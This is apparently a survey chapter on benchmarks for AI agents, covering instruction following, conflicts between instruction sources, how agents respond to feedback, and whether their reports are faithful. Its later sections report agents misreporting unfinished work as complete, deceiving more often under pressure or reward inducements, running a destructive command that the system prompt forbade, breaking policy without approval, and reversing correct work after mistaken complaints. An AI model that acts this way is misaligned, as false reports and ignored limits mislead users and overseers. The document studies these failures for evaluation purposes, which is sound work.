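If an agent always writes short reports, keeping one under 200 words when told to is weak evidence that it follows instructions. Huang and colleagues designed Harness-IF (July 2026) to separate obedience from habit. They ran tasks on nine models with a rule withheld to see what the models did by default. If at least five of the nine agreed, the researchers used that behaviour to label the rule as matching or opposing the default. They could recover this evidence for only 287 of the 642 rules, so many of the other labels rest on their own judgement.

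The main test has 60 multi-turn coding tasks. In each task, the agent gets 25 to 35 rules, of which 10 to 27 can be scored. Twelve models attempted each task three times. They followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the applicable rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against the default. Every model scored lower on these rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 points.

The drop varies between models, so it can change how two of them compare. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed 79.0% of all rules and GLM-5.1 obeyed 78.8%, but on rules that went against the models' default behaviour, GLM-5.1 led by 75.2% to 71.9%. The benchmark can't reliably separate models with similar scores, so that lead might not hold if the test were repeated. A builder can still use the method by running each task once without its rules to see which rules the agent would have followed anyway.

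### Whether it matters where a rule is written

A company could put a rule protecting archived records in the system prompt, a project file or the manager's message. In the main Harness-IF test, agents obeyed 79.1% of the rules in project files, 73.6% of those in system prompts and 54.5% of those in user messages. Each place held different rules, and all the scored rules in user messages went against the default, so these results don't show that agents neglect their users.

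Huang and colleagues ran a smaller, controlled experiment on conflicting instructions. They wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules, put the two rules of each pair in different places, and then swapped them. Over 916 runs with nine older models, system prompts, project files and user messages tied for first place, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78. Skill descriptions, which explain how to do a particular kind of job, came last at 4.56. Only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order.

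The experiment measures which of two contradictory rules an agent follows, not how often it obeys a rule that nothing contradicts. When a rule in a skill description conflicted with one elsewhere, agents usually followed the other rule, yet in the main test they obeyed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions. It is therefore still unclear whether agents obey the same rule equally well in all three main places. A builder could test this by running one task several times and moving a single rule from place to place, with no other instruction contradicting it.

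### When instructions conflict

Ding and colleagues published OctoBench in January 2026. They designed its 217 tasks so that the rules within each task are compatible. They ran eight models in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid) and used three model judges to score 7,098 checks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 85.6% of checks and 28.1% of whole tasks. The other seven models passed 80% to 84% of checks but only 10% to 18% of whole tasks.

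Each task in a separate set of 32 contains one deliberate contradiction between two sources of instructions. The researchers gave the models no order of priority and recorded which source each model followed. Models followed the system prompt over project files in 61% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and user messages over project files in 67% to 96%. Results were mixed when the system prompt conflicted with the user. The table shows how often each model followed the system prompt in these conflicts, both overall and for three kinds of rule.

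| Model | All conflicts (%) | No emoji (%) | Under 300 words (%) | Never run a destructive command (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 83 | 67 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56 | 100 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 48 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 47 | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
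| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 36 | 0 | 60 | 25 |

The overall figures don't show the most important difference. MiniMax-M2 and ChatGLM-4.6 have almost identical scores in the first column. But when a user asked for a command that discards recent work, which the system prompt had absolutely forbidden, MiniMax-M2 always refused and ChatGLM-4.6 always ran it. In one case, ChatGLM-4.6 checked the state of the project and suggested a backup before running the command, so a judge that looked only for signs of caution might have passed it.

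Project files lost to both other sources here but tied with them in Harness-IF. Both experiments are small and used different models and different contradictions, so neither supports a general ranking. A builder whose agent depends on a project file should test the conflicts likely to arise in that project.

OctoBench's percentages show which instruction a model followed, but an evaluator must still decide which one it should have followed. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, which settles the case of the destructive command. Other cases are harder. In one OctoBench conflict, the system prompt requires English only, but the user writes that they can't read English and asks for Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model to keep to English, so a scorer that always favours the system prompt would pass only that model, even though the user couldn't read its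 replies.

### Rules that have to last

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep following rules over a long job. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent builds a piece of software over an average of seven user messages. A project file sets rules for the whole job, and each message can add rules or replace earlier ones. The scorer checks about 13 constraints after every turn, or 91 per task. Code handles simple checks, such as an exact number of lines, and a judge agent that can inspect and run the project handles the rest. The messages are fixed in advance, so every agent receives the same requests regardless of how well it did on earlier ones.

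Wen and colleagues tested 11 models in Claude Code. The table shows five of them, with all figures as percentages.

| Model | Constraints met, turns 1–2 | Constraints met, turns 9–10 | Constraints met, all turns | Turns with every constraint met, 1–2 | Turns with every constraint met, 9–10 | Turns with every constraint met, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 27.6 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
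| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.7 | 62.5 | 73.2 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

A short test would have overrated Gemini 3.1 Pro. After two turns, it had the highest share of perfect turns and met almost as many constraints as Claude Opus 4.6. By turns 9 and 10, it was 18 points behind Opus in the share of individual constraints met.

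The sharp drop in perfect turns is probably due in part to the growing number of rules, since a longer list is harder to satisfy completely. The share of individual constraints followed doesn't have this problem, and it also fell for all 11 models. Forgetting may not explain all of that fall either, since the user later asks for changes to a larger and more complicated project, and only the longer tasks reach turn 9.

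Rules in the project file held up better over time than rules in the user's messages. This suggests putting lasting rules in the project file, though the two places held different rules, which may explain some of the difference. In messages, agents had more trouble with rules that replaced an earlier rule than with new ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that the old rule interferes with its replacement because it is still in the conversation. A builder can test for this by having the manager first ask for a report under 200 words, then later allow 400 and list details to include that won't fit in 200.

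### When following the letter is bad service

All these benchmarks credit an agent for obeying stated rules, which is right only if the rules capture what the user wants. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy a ticket for a popular concert. The agent rents cloud servers that pose as millions of buyers and crowd everyone else out of the queue. It has broken no rule in the request, so it would get full marks on a checklist made from the request.

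The request itself can also be mistaken. Suppose the company's newsletter keeps bouncing, and the sales manager tells the agent to fix this by deleting the record of every customer who has no email address. The newsletter never goes to those customers. The bounces come from misspelled addresses, so an agent that follows her instruction exactly will delete useful records without stopping the bounces.

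Programmers call it an XY problem when someone wants one thing, assumes a certain method will achieve it, and asks only about the method. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) announces a benchmark of such questions from the research institute Ai2. It gives the example of a person who asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the problem is that the cupcakes are too warm to frost.

XYBench contains 8,115 questions, according to PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, five models included a solution to the person's real problem in 59% to 71% of their answers. They made that solution the focus in only 35% to 41% of answers, compared with 55% for the top-rated human answers. When the models chose between two finished answers, they picked the one that focused on the real goal 71% to 84% of the time, so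 they could often recognise a better answer than they wrote. An added instruction to correct any misconception helped them identify more of them but hardly changed what their answers focused on. A scorer should therefore check which solution an answer recommends first, since a reader can easily miss a better one in the last paragraph.

XYBench scores written answers, while *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same weakness in agents by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from existing benchmarks. The suggestion is worded as a belief, such as "I think the issue is in...", so an agent can disregard it without breaking a rule. The original request and verifier stay the same, so a lower score shows that the suggestion misled the agent.

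When requests included misleading suggestions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 67.9% to 61.7%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the suggestions for its own test and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote those for Claude. But misleading suggestions lowered scores in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. A general warning in the system prompt about such requests helped only partly.

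The manager's request is harder to score than these because she gave an order. An agent that corrects the misspelled addresses instead of deleting the records may stop the bounces, but it has overruled her without telling her, and she may have had another reason for wanting those records gone. The agent should tell her what is causing the bounces before deleting anything and let her decide. If she insists, and the deletion is within her authority, the agent should carry it out, preferably in a way she can reverse.

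An evaluator can score this if the task's author records the user's goal separately from the method she asks for, and marks which rules are firm. The agent may question a suggested method, but it must follow a firm rule, such as the ban on touching archived records, even if breaking it would be faster. The evaluator can then check whether the agent raised the problem before its first deletion, whether it waited for the user's decision, and whether the final database serves her goal.

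As with clarifying questions, the evaluation needs a control case in which the same order makes sense. The manager might say that customers without an email address have closed their accounts and that the company must erase them. An agent that argues with her in this version wastes her time.

The simulated user's stubbornness also affects the result. In XYEval's customer-service tasks, the user gives up the bad idea as soon as the agent objects, but GPT-5.5's score still fell from 89.1% to 68.8%. Agents did even worse when Wu and colleagues simulated a user who wanted a detailed explanation before agreeing to a better solution.

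## Scoring how an agent responds to feedback

The sales manager is right when she tells the agent to keep the older record in each pair, because the invoices refer to it. But users also complain about correct work. Suppose she opens a list with a filter that hides archived records and tells the agent that it deleted them. The records all still exist, so if the agent restores them from a backup, it will create a second copy of each.

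A user's comment can lead to four outcomes. The agent can adopt or ignore a valid correction, and it can resist or obey a mistaken one. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) defines a missed correction as a fault left in place after a valid comment, and a false reversal as something right that the agent breaks because of a mistaken comment.

The table uses invented numbers for three agents that each receive ten valid corrections and ten mistaken complaints.

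| Agent | Valid corrections adopted | Mistaken complaints obeyed | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives in | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Checks first | 8 | 1 | 85 |
| Never gives in | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A scorer that counts only adopted corrections puts the agent that always gives in first, although it ruins every piece of correct work the user questions. Balanced accuracy avoids this. If $p_{SC}$ is the share of valid corrections that succeed and $p_{FR}$ the share of mistaken complaints that cause a false reversal, it is

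$$\frac{(1 - p_{FR}) + p_{SC}}{2}.$$

One error may waste more time than the other. If the manager loses 60 minutes to broken work and 20 to an unfixed fault, her average loss per comment is 30 minutes with an agent that always gives in, 10 with one that never gives in, and 5 with one that checks.

Bui bases the score only on the agent's work, regardless of what it says in reply. An agent that apologises but leaves correct work unchanged has not made a false reversal. If an agent accepts a valid correction but gets the fix wrong, that counts as a missed correction, so missed corrections can come from a lack of skill as well as from stubbornness. When the user changes a requirement partway through, as in REALCLI, the comment counts as valid even though the earlier work met the original requirement.

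To sort comments this way, the evaluator must know the state of the work when the user speaks. In one of Bui's tests, built on 110 coding tasks, the agent submits its code and a reviewer complains about one requirement. A hidden test then checks whether the code meets it. The same complaint can be valid for one agent and mistaken for another, so the evaluator can't judge it from its wording alone.

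### Another attempt, with and without feedback

If an agent fails, receives feedback and then succeeds, the feedback may have helped, or the agent may have succeeded just because it tried again. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$), even without feedback.

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SEQ@K*, published in October, compare the two directly. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds. Seq@K is the probability of success within $K$ attempts when the model gets feedback after each failure. Let $x$ be the task, $Y_t$ the answer on attempt $t$, and $V(Y_t)$ 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Both measures average the expected value of $\max_t V(Y_t)$ over all tasks. They differ in what the model $\pi$ sees before each attempt:

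$$\text{Pass@K: } Y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x) \qquad \text{Seq@K: } Y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, H_{t-1}),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ contains the earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

The researchers tested 16 models on seven benchmarks of instruction following, specialist reasoning, health, research and programming, though no benchmark included all 16. On AdvancedIF, which tests instruction following, Claude Sonnet came last of seven models when they made five independent attempts, but tied for first when they received feedback. Feedback narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 33.3 percentage points to 6.7, or two of the 30 tasks. On HumanEval Pro, a programming test with four models, the gap grew from 10.8 points to 51.7.

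These differences affect which model a builder should choose. Yen and colleagues used ten HumanEval Pro tasks to pick models, then gave those models new tasks with feedback. Models picked by Pass@5 solved 70.8% of the new tasks on average, and models picked by Seq@3 solved 96.8%. Across 26 pairings of model and benchmark, the gain from extra independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08).

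A language model also assessed 842 revisions, classifying 44% as addressing all the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. In one task, a model advising on side jobs was supposed to decline off-topic questions, such as whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered that question on all five attempts, even after being told it should have declined, and changed only the painting job it recommended. On the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt.

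Some revisions dealt with all the feedback and still failed because they broke a requirement the model had met before. A scorer should therefore recheck every requirement after each revision, including those the user didn't mention.

A gain after feedback is hard to interpret without independent attempts as a control. In *AGENCYBENCH*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks such as building a game, and a simulated user told them which criteria they had failed and why. GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 28.1% with up to one round of feedback to 53.1% with up to two, while DeepSeek-V3.2's stayed at 9.4%. Li and colleagues call this measure Pass@k, but the attempts aren't independent, and the design doesn't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of more time. The relative gains they report are also misleading, because Kimi-K2-Thinking's 300% gain is a rise of 18.7 percentage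 points, from 6.3% to 25.0%, while GPT-5.2's 89% gain is a rise of 25 points.

### When feedback does the agent's work

Very detailed feedback can tell the agent most of what it was supposed to work out. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 1,000 problems, including law essays and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. A model answers, then can revise up to four times. In self-refinement, it isn't told what was wrong. In guided refinement, it receives the checklist items it failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every item.

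| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, not told what failed | Fifth turn, told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Across all 34 models, none newer than 2025, self-refinement changed the pass rate by −2.5 to +2.6 points. Guided refinement raised it by 22 to 85 points.

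The guided models were shown part of the checklist used to grade them. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.8% when it received the whole checklist but wasn't told which items it had failed. Seeing the criteria therefore accounted for 44.5 of the 63.4 points between its unguided and guided results, and learning which ones it had missed accounted for the other 18.9. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half the items, models fixed those but struggled with the rest.

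Yen and colleagues found something similar on a benchmark of specialist reasoning. They took the requirements a model failed at first and counted how many it met in its best later attempt.

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5 |
| Only that it had failed | 34.4 |
| A critique by a model without the marking criteria | 36.8 |
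| A critique by a model with the marking criteria | 73.8 |

A simulated user who has the marking criteria can therefore double the repair rate, while a critic without the criteria may add nothing. In programming, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when told only that its code had failed than when it made independent attempts, probably because it could work out the fault itself.

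A builder can control the amount of help by writing the user's comments at fixed levels of detail before any agent runs. For the wrongly merged customers, the manager's comment might be one of these:

| Level | Comment |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The merge isn't right. |
| Symptom | Some invoices now refer to customers that don't exist. |
| Failed requirement | You kept the newer record in some pairs. |
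| Repair | Restore the older record in each pair and delete the newer one. |

An agent that recovers after being told only the symptom has found the cause itself. If it needs to be told the repair, it has only followed another instruction. Comments should therefore be equally specific for every agent, and running the test at two or more levels of detail shows how much help each agent needs. The manager could also mention only one wrongly merged pair, to test whether the agent looks for others. The baseline is another attempt with no comment.

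The harness should also keep the same history for every agent. When Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on a health benchmark but hardly changed on the programming benchmarks.

### Coding sessions led by a user

In Seq@K and RefineBench, the model submits a complete answer before it receives any feedback. In *SWE-INTERACT*, from June 2026, a simulated developer opens with a vague request and adds the other requirements as feedback while the agent builds. The 75 tasks, and the tests that check the final code, come from three existing coding benchmarks. *SWE-INTERACT* models the developer on the most common type of user in a collection of real sessions, a terse expert who is particular about details. It compares this developer with a neutral user who states the requirements when the agent asks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

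| Agent | Complete request, no user | Neutral user | Exacting user played by Claude Opus 4.7 | Exacting user played by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

The two strongest agents solved about half as many tasks with the exacting user as with the complete request. Most of that drop also occurred with the neutral user, in conversations half as long, so the way the agents handle a stream of corrections may not be the main cause. Part of the drop probably comes from receiving a long specification through another model's messages, which can omit details.

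The ranking also changed with the model that played the user. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, but lower when GPT-5.5 did. Each run had only 75 tasks, so either lead could be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 also labelled the causes of 287 failed runs. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, misunderstandings 14%, and requirements the user never mentioned 12%. Only some of these causes are failures to use feedback. The final code of the GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 agents appeared to address over 90% of the user's goals on average, but passed the tests in at most 27% of runs. A scorer should therefore record separately whether the user gave a requirement, whether the agent attempted it and whether the result works. Wu and colleagues' count of user corrections in SWE-Together doesn't distinguish these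 cases.

### Users who edit the code themselves

Users sometimes give feedback by editing the files themselves. Tan, Meng and colleagues (*SWE-Touch*, August 2026) analysed real coding sessions and found that users had changed the code in 59% of them. Their benchmark tests a difficult case, in which the user's change conflicts with the task.

For each task, the researchers used earlier runs by three models to find the code that matters most. Another agent wrote a plausible but wrong edit to that code, seven lines long on average. The tests had to fail both with the edit alone and with the edit plus the reference solution, so the agent being tested couldn't succeed by adding a correct fix and ignoring the edit. When that agent opened or changed that part of the code, the harness applied the edit and sent a message attributing it to the user. This could happen up to three times per run.

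Nine models attempted 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times each. The edits lowered their average success rate by 7.7 points. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | Solved alone (%) | Solved with conflicting edits (%) | Rank alone | Rank with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 2 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 3 | 8 |
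| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | 9 | 9 |

The controls suggest that the conflict, rather than the interruption, lowered success. Across seven models, helpful edits that didn't complete the task changed the average by only 0.1 points. Messages without an edit had small, inconsistent effects in the four models that received them, while edits without a message lowered success in all four.

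Tan and colleagues then examined runs in which a model failed with the user's edits on a task it had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 left it in place in only 17.2% of its failures. More often, it replaced the code with something else that was wrong. So a low success rate can mean that an agent defers too readily or that it repairs badly, and the builder would need to address these problems differently.

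The scoring assumes that the original bug report overrides the user's later edit. But a real developer might have changed her mind, in which case an agent would be right to keep her code. The simulated user spoke only when the agent reached the relevant code, so the agent had no reliable way to ask whether the edit was deliberate. A benchmark builder could have the simulated user answer that question when asked, and give agents credit for asking it.

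### Giving in to wrong complaints

Bui tried to make agents resist mistaken complaints without ignoring valid ones. Before reading the user's reply, the agent privately lists its main claims about the work, how it checked each one and how confident it is in each. If the user then objects vaguely to a well-supported claim, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the objection is specific, the agent runs a check before changing anything.

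In one experiment, five Gemini models each reviewed 20 finished reports and calculations. Fifteen were correct but received mistaken criticism, and the other five were flawed and received a valid correction. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Method | False reversals (%) | Successful corrections (%) | Correct after review (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
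| Standard agent | 54.7 | 96 | 58 | 71 |
| List written after reading the complaint | 45.3 | 96 | 65 | 75 |
| List written before reading the complaint | 12.0 | 92 | 89 | 90 |

If only successful corrections counted, the standard agent would rank above the much better agent in the last row. The share of work that is correct after review can also mislead. Three quarters of the drafts were correct before review, so an agent that ignored every comment would have scored 75%, well above the standard agent. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of drafts that were correct before review.

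Telling agents to stand firm worked less well. On 476 exam questions, half with a valid hint and half with a mistaken one, stronger instructions to resist hints reduced false reversals only by making the models reject more valid hints.

Counting only false reversals also leaves out wasted work. In coding sessions adapted from SWE-INTERACT, the standard Gemini 3.8 Flash agent edited files after 80% of mistaken complaints but broke a working requirement after only 5% of them. An evaluator should count unnecessary edits separately, since the user has to review them.

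Bui tested only Gemini models, and the mistaken complaints were mostly brief objections with no failing example. These may be easier to resist than a confident, detailed complaint or one that mixes right and wrong points. If only the valid comments contain details, an agent can also score well by judging the wording. The test with the hidden check is stronger in this respect. In that test, a simpler list of claims and confidence levels reduced false reversals in all four models, from 9–21% to 0–9%, and three of the four finished with more working code.

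### Whether the feedback made the difference

Another approach is to judge directly whether an agent used the feedback it received. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a feedback utilization rate, testing human-agent teams on 397 tasks ranging from retail service to research. GPT-4.1 scores whether the human's feedback was actionable and whether the agent used it in its later work. The rate excludes runs without feedback.

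With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on coding tasks rose from 52.2% to 63.5% when the simulated human volunteered information at a fixed point as well as responding to the agent, but the feedback utilization rate fell from 0.20 to 0.16. On research tasks, both measures rose.

The rate may be lower in coding because early information prevented the mistakes that were easiest to correct, leaving feedback only in harder runs. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that feedback became less useful. The rate also depends on both the quality of the user's comments and the agent's response to them. An agent can faithfully incorporate a comment that is wrong or has no effect on the result.

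To learn whether feedback causes success, an evaluator has to give it in some runs and withhold it in others. HAS-Bench includes a similar experiment, in which the human could only answer questions, only give feedback, only approve or block actions, or do all three. Among tasks that call for repeated checking and that GPT-4.1 had failed alone, it solved 31% with only feedback, 24% with all three kinds of help, 17% with only approvals and 14% with only answers. Some of these tasks might have been solved on any second run, and rerunning them without a human would show how many.

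## Scoring whether an agent's account of its work and reasons is true

When the agent has finished with the customer database, it tells the sales manager that it merged 412 pairs of duplicates and left the archived records alone. She asks why it treated two particular records as one customer, and it answers that they had the same email address. An evaluator can check whether the report matches what the agent did, whether the shared email address was why it merged those two records, and whether the manager can use the agent's account to find a mistake. These need separate tests because an agent can count its merges correctly and still invent a reason for one of them, and even a true account doesn't help the manager if it's so long that she misses the important line.

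### Reports of work the agent didn't finish

The plainest false report is a claim to have finished. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define it with two yes-or-no judgements. For an instruction $x$, a trajectory $\tau$ and a final report $R$, $\phi_{\text{exec}}(x,\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory supports the conclusion that the agent did the task as required. $\phi_{\text{report}}(x,R)$ is 1 if the agent claims or strongly implies in the report that it did. The report is unfaithful when

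$$\phi_{\text{exec}}(x,\tau) < \phi_{\text{report}}(x,R),$$

which can happen only if the first is 0 and the second is 1. The definition ignores agents that finish and fail to say so. It also makes no claim about intent, which a trajectory can't establish.

To get enough failures to study, the researchers used tasks that no agent could complete. They took five kinds from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the first, the tool for reading a file is broken. In the second, the file opens but has nothing to do with the question. The third puts a decoy with a similar name next to a file the agent can't use. The fourth asks for a document the agent can't download, and the fifth asks for one that doesn't exist. Since success is impossible, $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ is 0 on every run, and the annotators only have to read the report. An agent that answers from a web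 search or from memory still counts as faithful if it discloses this, but one that presents the decoy's contents as the requested file does not.

Each task ran under three system prompts. One told the agent not to give up, a neutral one left out that instruction, and the third told the agent to report anything it couldn't verify. The table shows how often the agent's reports were unfaithful, without and with the correction method the paper is named after.

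| Model | System prompt | Unfaithful reports (%) | Unfaithful reports with MCAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up | 57.9 | 18.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | Report limits | 37.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up | 80.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Report limits | 33.1 | 9.8 |

These models are small, so their rates are weak evidence about the leading models. The effect of the prompt is more useful to a builder. Asking for honesty more than halved Qwen3-8B's rate, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

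MCAIR reads the model's internal activations during the run and estimates the risk of a false report. If the risk is high, it prompts the agent to review its evidence. This cut the rates by an average of 40.6 percentage points, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

The usual alternative is a model judge, whose accuracy depends on the evidence it is given. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected unfaithful reports with an F1 of 0.62 to 0.68 when given only the final answer, and 0.70 to 0.77 when also given the last 30% of the trajectory. The rest of the trajectory added nothing. GPT-4o-mini gained much less from the extra evidence, and did worse with it on Qwen3-8B's runs.

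Larger models from 2025 also failed the original tasks. When the reading tool was broken, GPT-4.1 didn't mention the failure in 27.5% of runs, the lowest rate of 11 models. Kimi K2 didn't mention it in 97.5%. Guo and colleagues also found that some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the downloaded file.

### How the setting changes the rate

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in October 2026. Each of its 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and a version with the same facts and tools but an added inducement to misreport. The inducement may be pressure (a missed deadline could get the agent replaced), a reward, a gap in oversight, or a conflict between goals. A tool that fails returns an explicit error message, so an agent that reports success has contrary evidence in its context. In the long tasks, new facts arrive during the work and the agent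 has to correct what it recorded earlier.

Claude Fable 5 judged the runs and agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The table shows the percentage of runs it judged deceptive for six of the models.

| Model | Tool use, neutral | Tool use, induced | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 | 36.8 | 1.5 | 47.8 |
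| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.9 | 27.1 | 33.1 | 94.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 | 54.8 | 3.1 | 99.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1 | 66.6 | 54.7 | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 | 36.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8 | 80.6 | 21.7 | 99.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 look equally honest on the neutral long tasks. With an inducement, Grok 4.5 misreported in nearly every run and GPT-5.6 Sol in about half, so testing only on neutral tasks would have missed the difference.

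But some of the induced versions come close to ordering the false report. In one, the agent assesses an insurance claim, new evidence contradicts the original conclusion, and the department requires the agent to keep that conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that complies misleads whoever reads the assessment, but it is following a bad instruction. A builder should score such cases separately from those where nobody asked for anything false.

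Adding more inducements doesn't make the test harder either. Claude Opus 5 misreported in 58.7% of runs when given a single incentive, but in only 19.3% when given all four kinds of inducement at once. Outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, perhaps because the manipulation had become obvious.

### Grading by the records left behind

Unless a task is impossible, the evaluator doesn't know the outcome in advance, so someone has to check it. The agent's message is poor evidence of the outcome. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who wants a quiet room added to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

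ThinkingBox catches this by ignoring the agent's claim and comparing the final database with the expected one, as tau-bench does. The quiet-room request must appear on the booking, and the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution. The agent can reach that state by any route. A model judge checks only whether the agent told the traveller that the room depends on availability, because no database field can show this. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a success only if it passes every check.

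Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* measures how many failures a reader of the transcript would have missed. Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 failed. Of the failed runs, 67.24% looked finished: the agent had called a tool that changes records, its last tool call had returned no explicit error, and its final message signalled completion. The database was wrong in 98.95% of all failures. In 43.30%, the agent had made a change nobody asked for, and in 25.36%, a required change was missing.

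The 67% is not a rate of false statements. In another of Microsoft's examples, a traveller wants to move from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and truthfully told the traveller that the change had gone through. This agent broke a rule without mentioning it, whereas the quiet-room agent reported something that never happened. ThinkingBox marks both as failures, and it would do the same to an agent that admitted it couldn't add the quiet-room request. Only 30 of its 507 tasks check the final message.

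A builder who wants to score honesty can use the check on the records as $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ and then read the message.

| Records | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate report | Needless alarm |
| Wrong | False completion | Honest failure |

The false completion rate should be calculated as a share of failed runs rather than all runs. Suppose one agent fails 10% of its tasks and hides every failure, while another fails 50% and hides a fifth of its failures. Both send a false report in 10% of all runs, but the first agent never tells its user about a failure.

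It also helps to record whether the agent could have known its report was false. If a tool returns a success message for a change it didn't save, the agent's report is false, but the agent had no reason to doubt it. If the tool returned an error and the agent reported success anyway, the agent is at fault.

### Checking a report one claim at a time

Checking only whether the agent finished the job leaves out most of what the sales manager wants to know. Suppose the agent overwrites three archived records, restores them from the backup and reports only that the job is finished. An evaluator who judges completion by the final records will rate that report as faithful.

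To catch this, the evaluator can split the report into separate claims, check each against the log, and search the log for events the report should have mentioned.

| Claim or event | Log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I backed up the table first." | Backup precedes the first deletion | True |
| "I merged 412 pairs." | 409 merges | False |
| "I left the archived records alone." | Three overwritten, then restored | False |
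| Restoring the three records | Not in the report | Omission |

This gives two figures, the share of claims that are true and the share of important events that the agent disclosed. Both are needed because an agent can get a perfect score on the first by making a single true claim, such as "I backed up the table first", and on the second by pasting in its whole log. The task's author should decide which events count as important before any agent runs, because a judge that sees the report first may overlook events the report leaves out.

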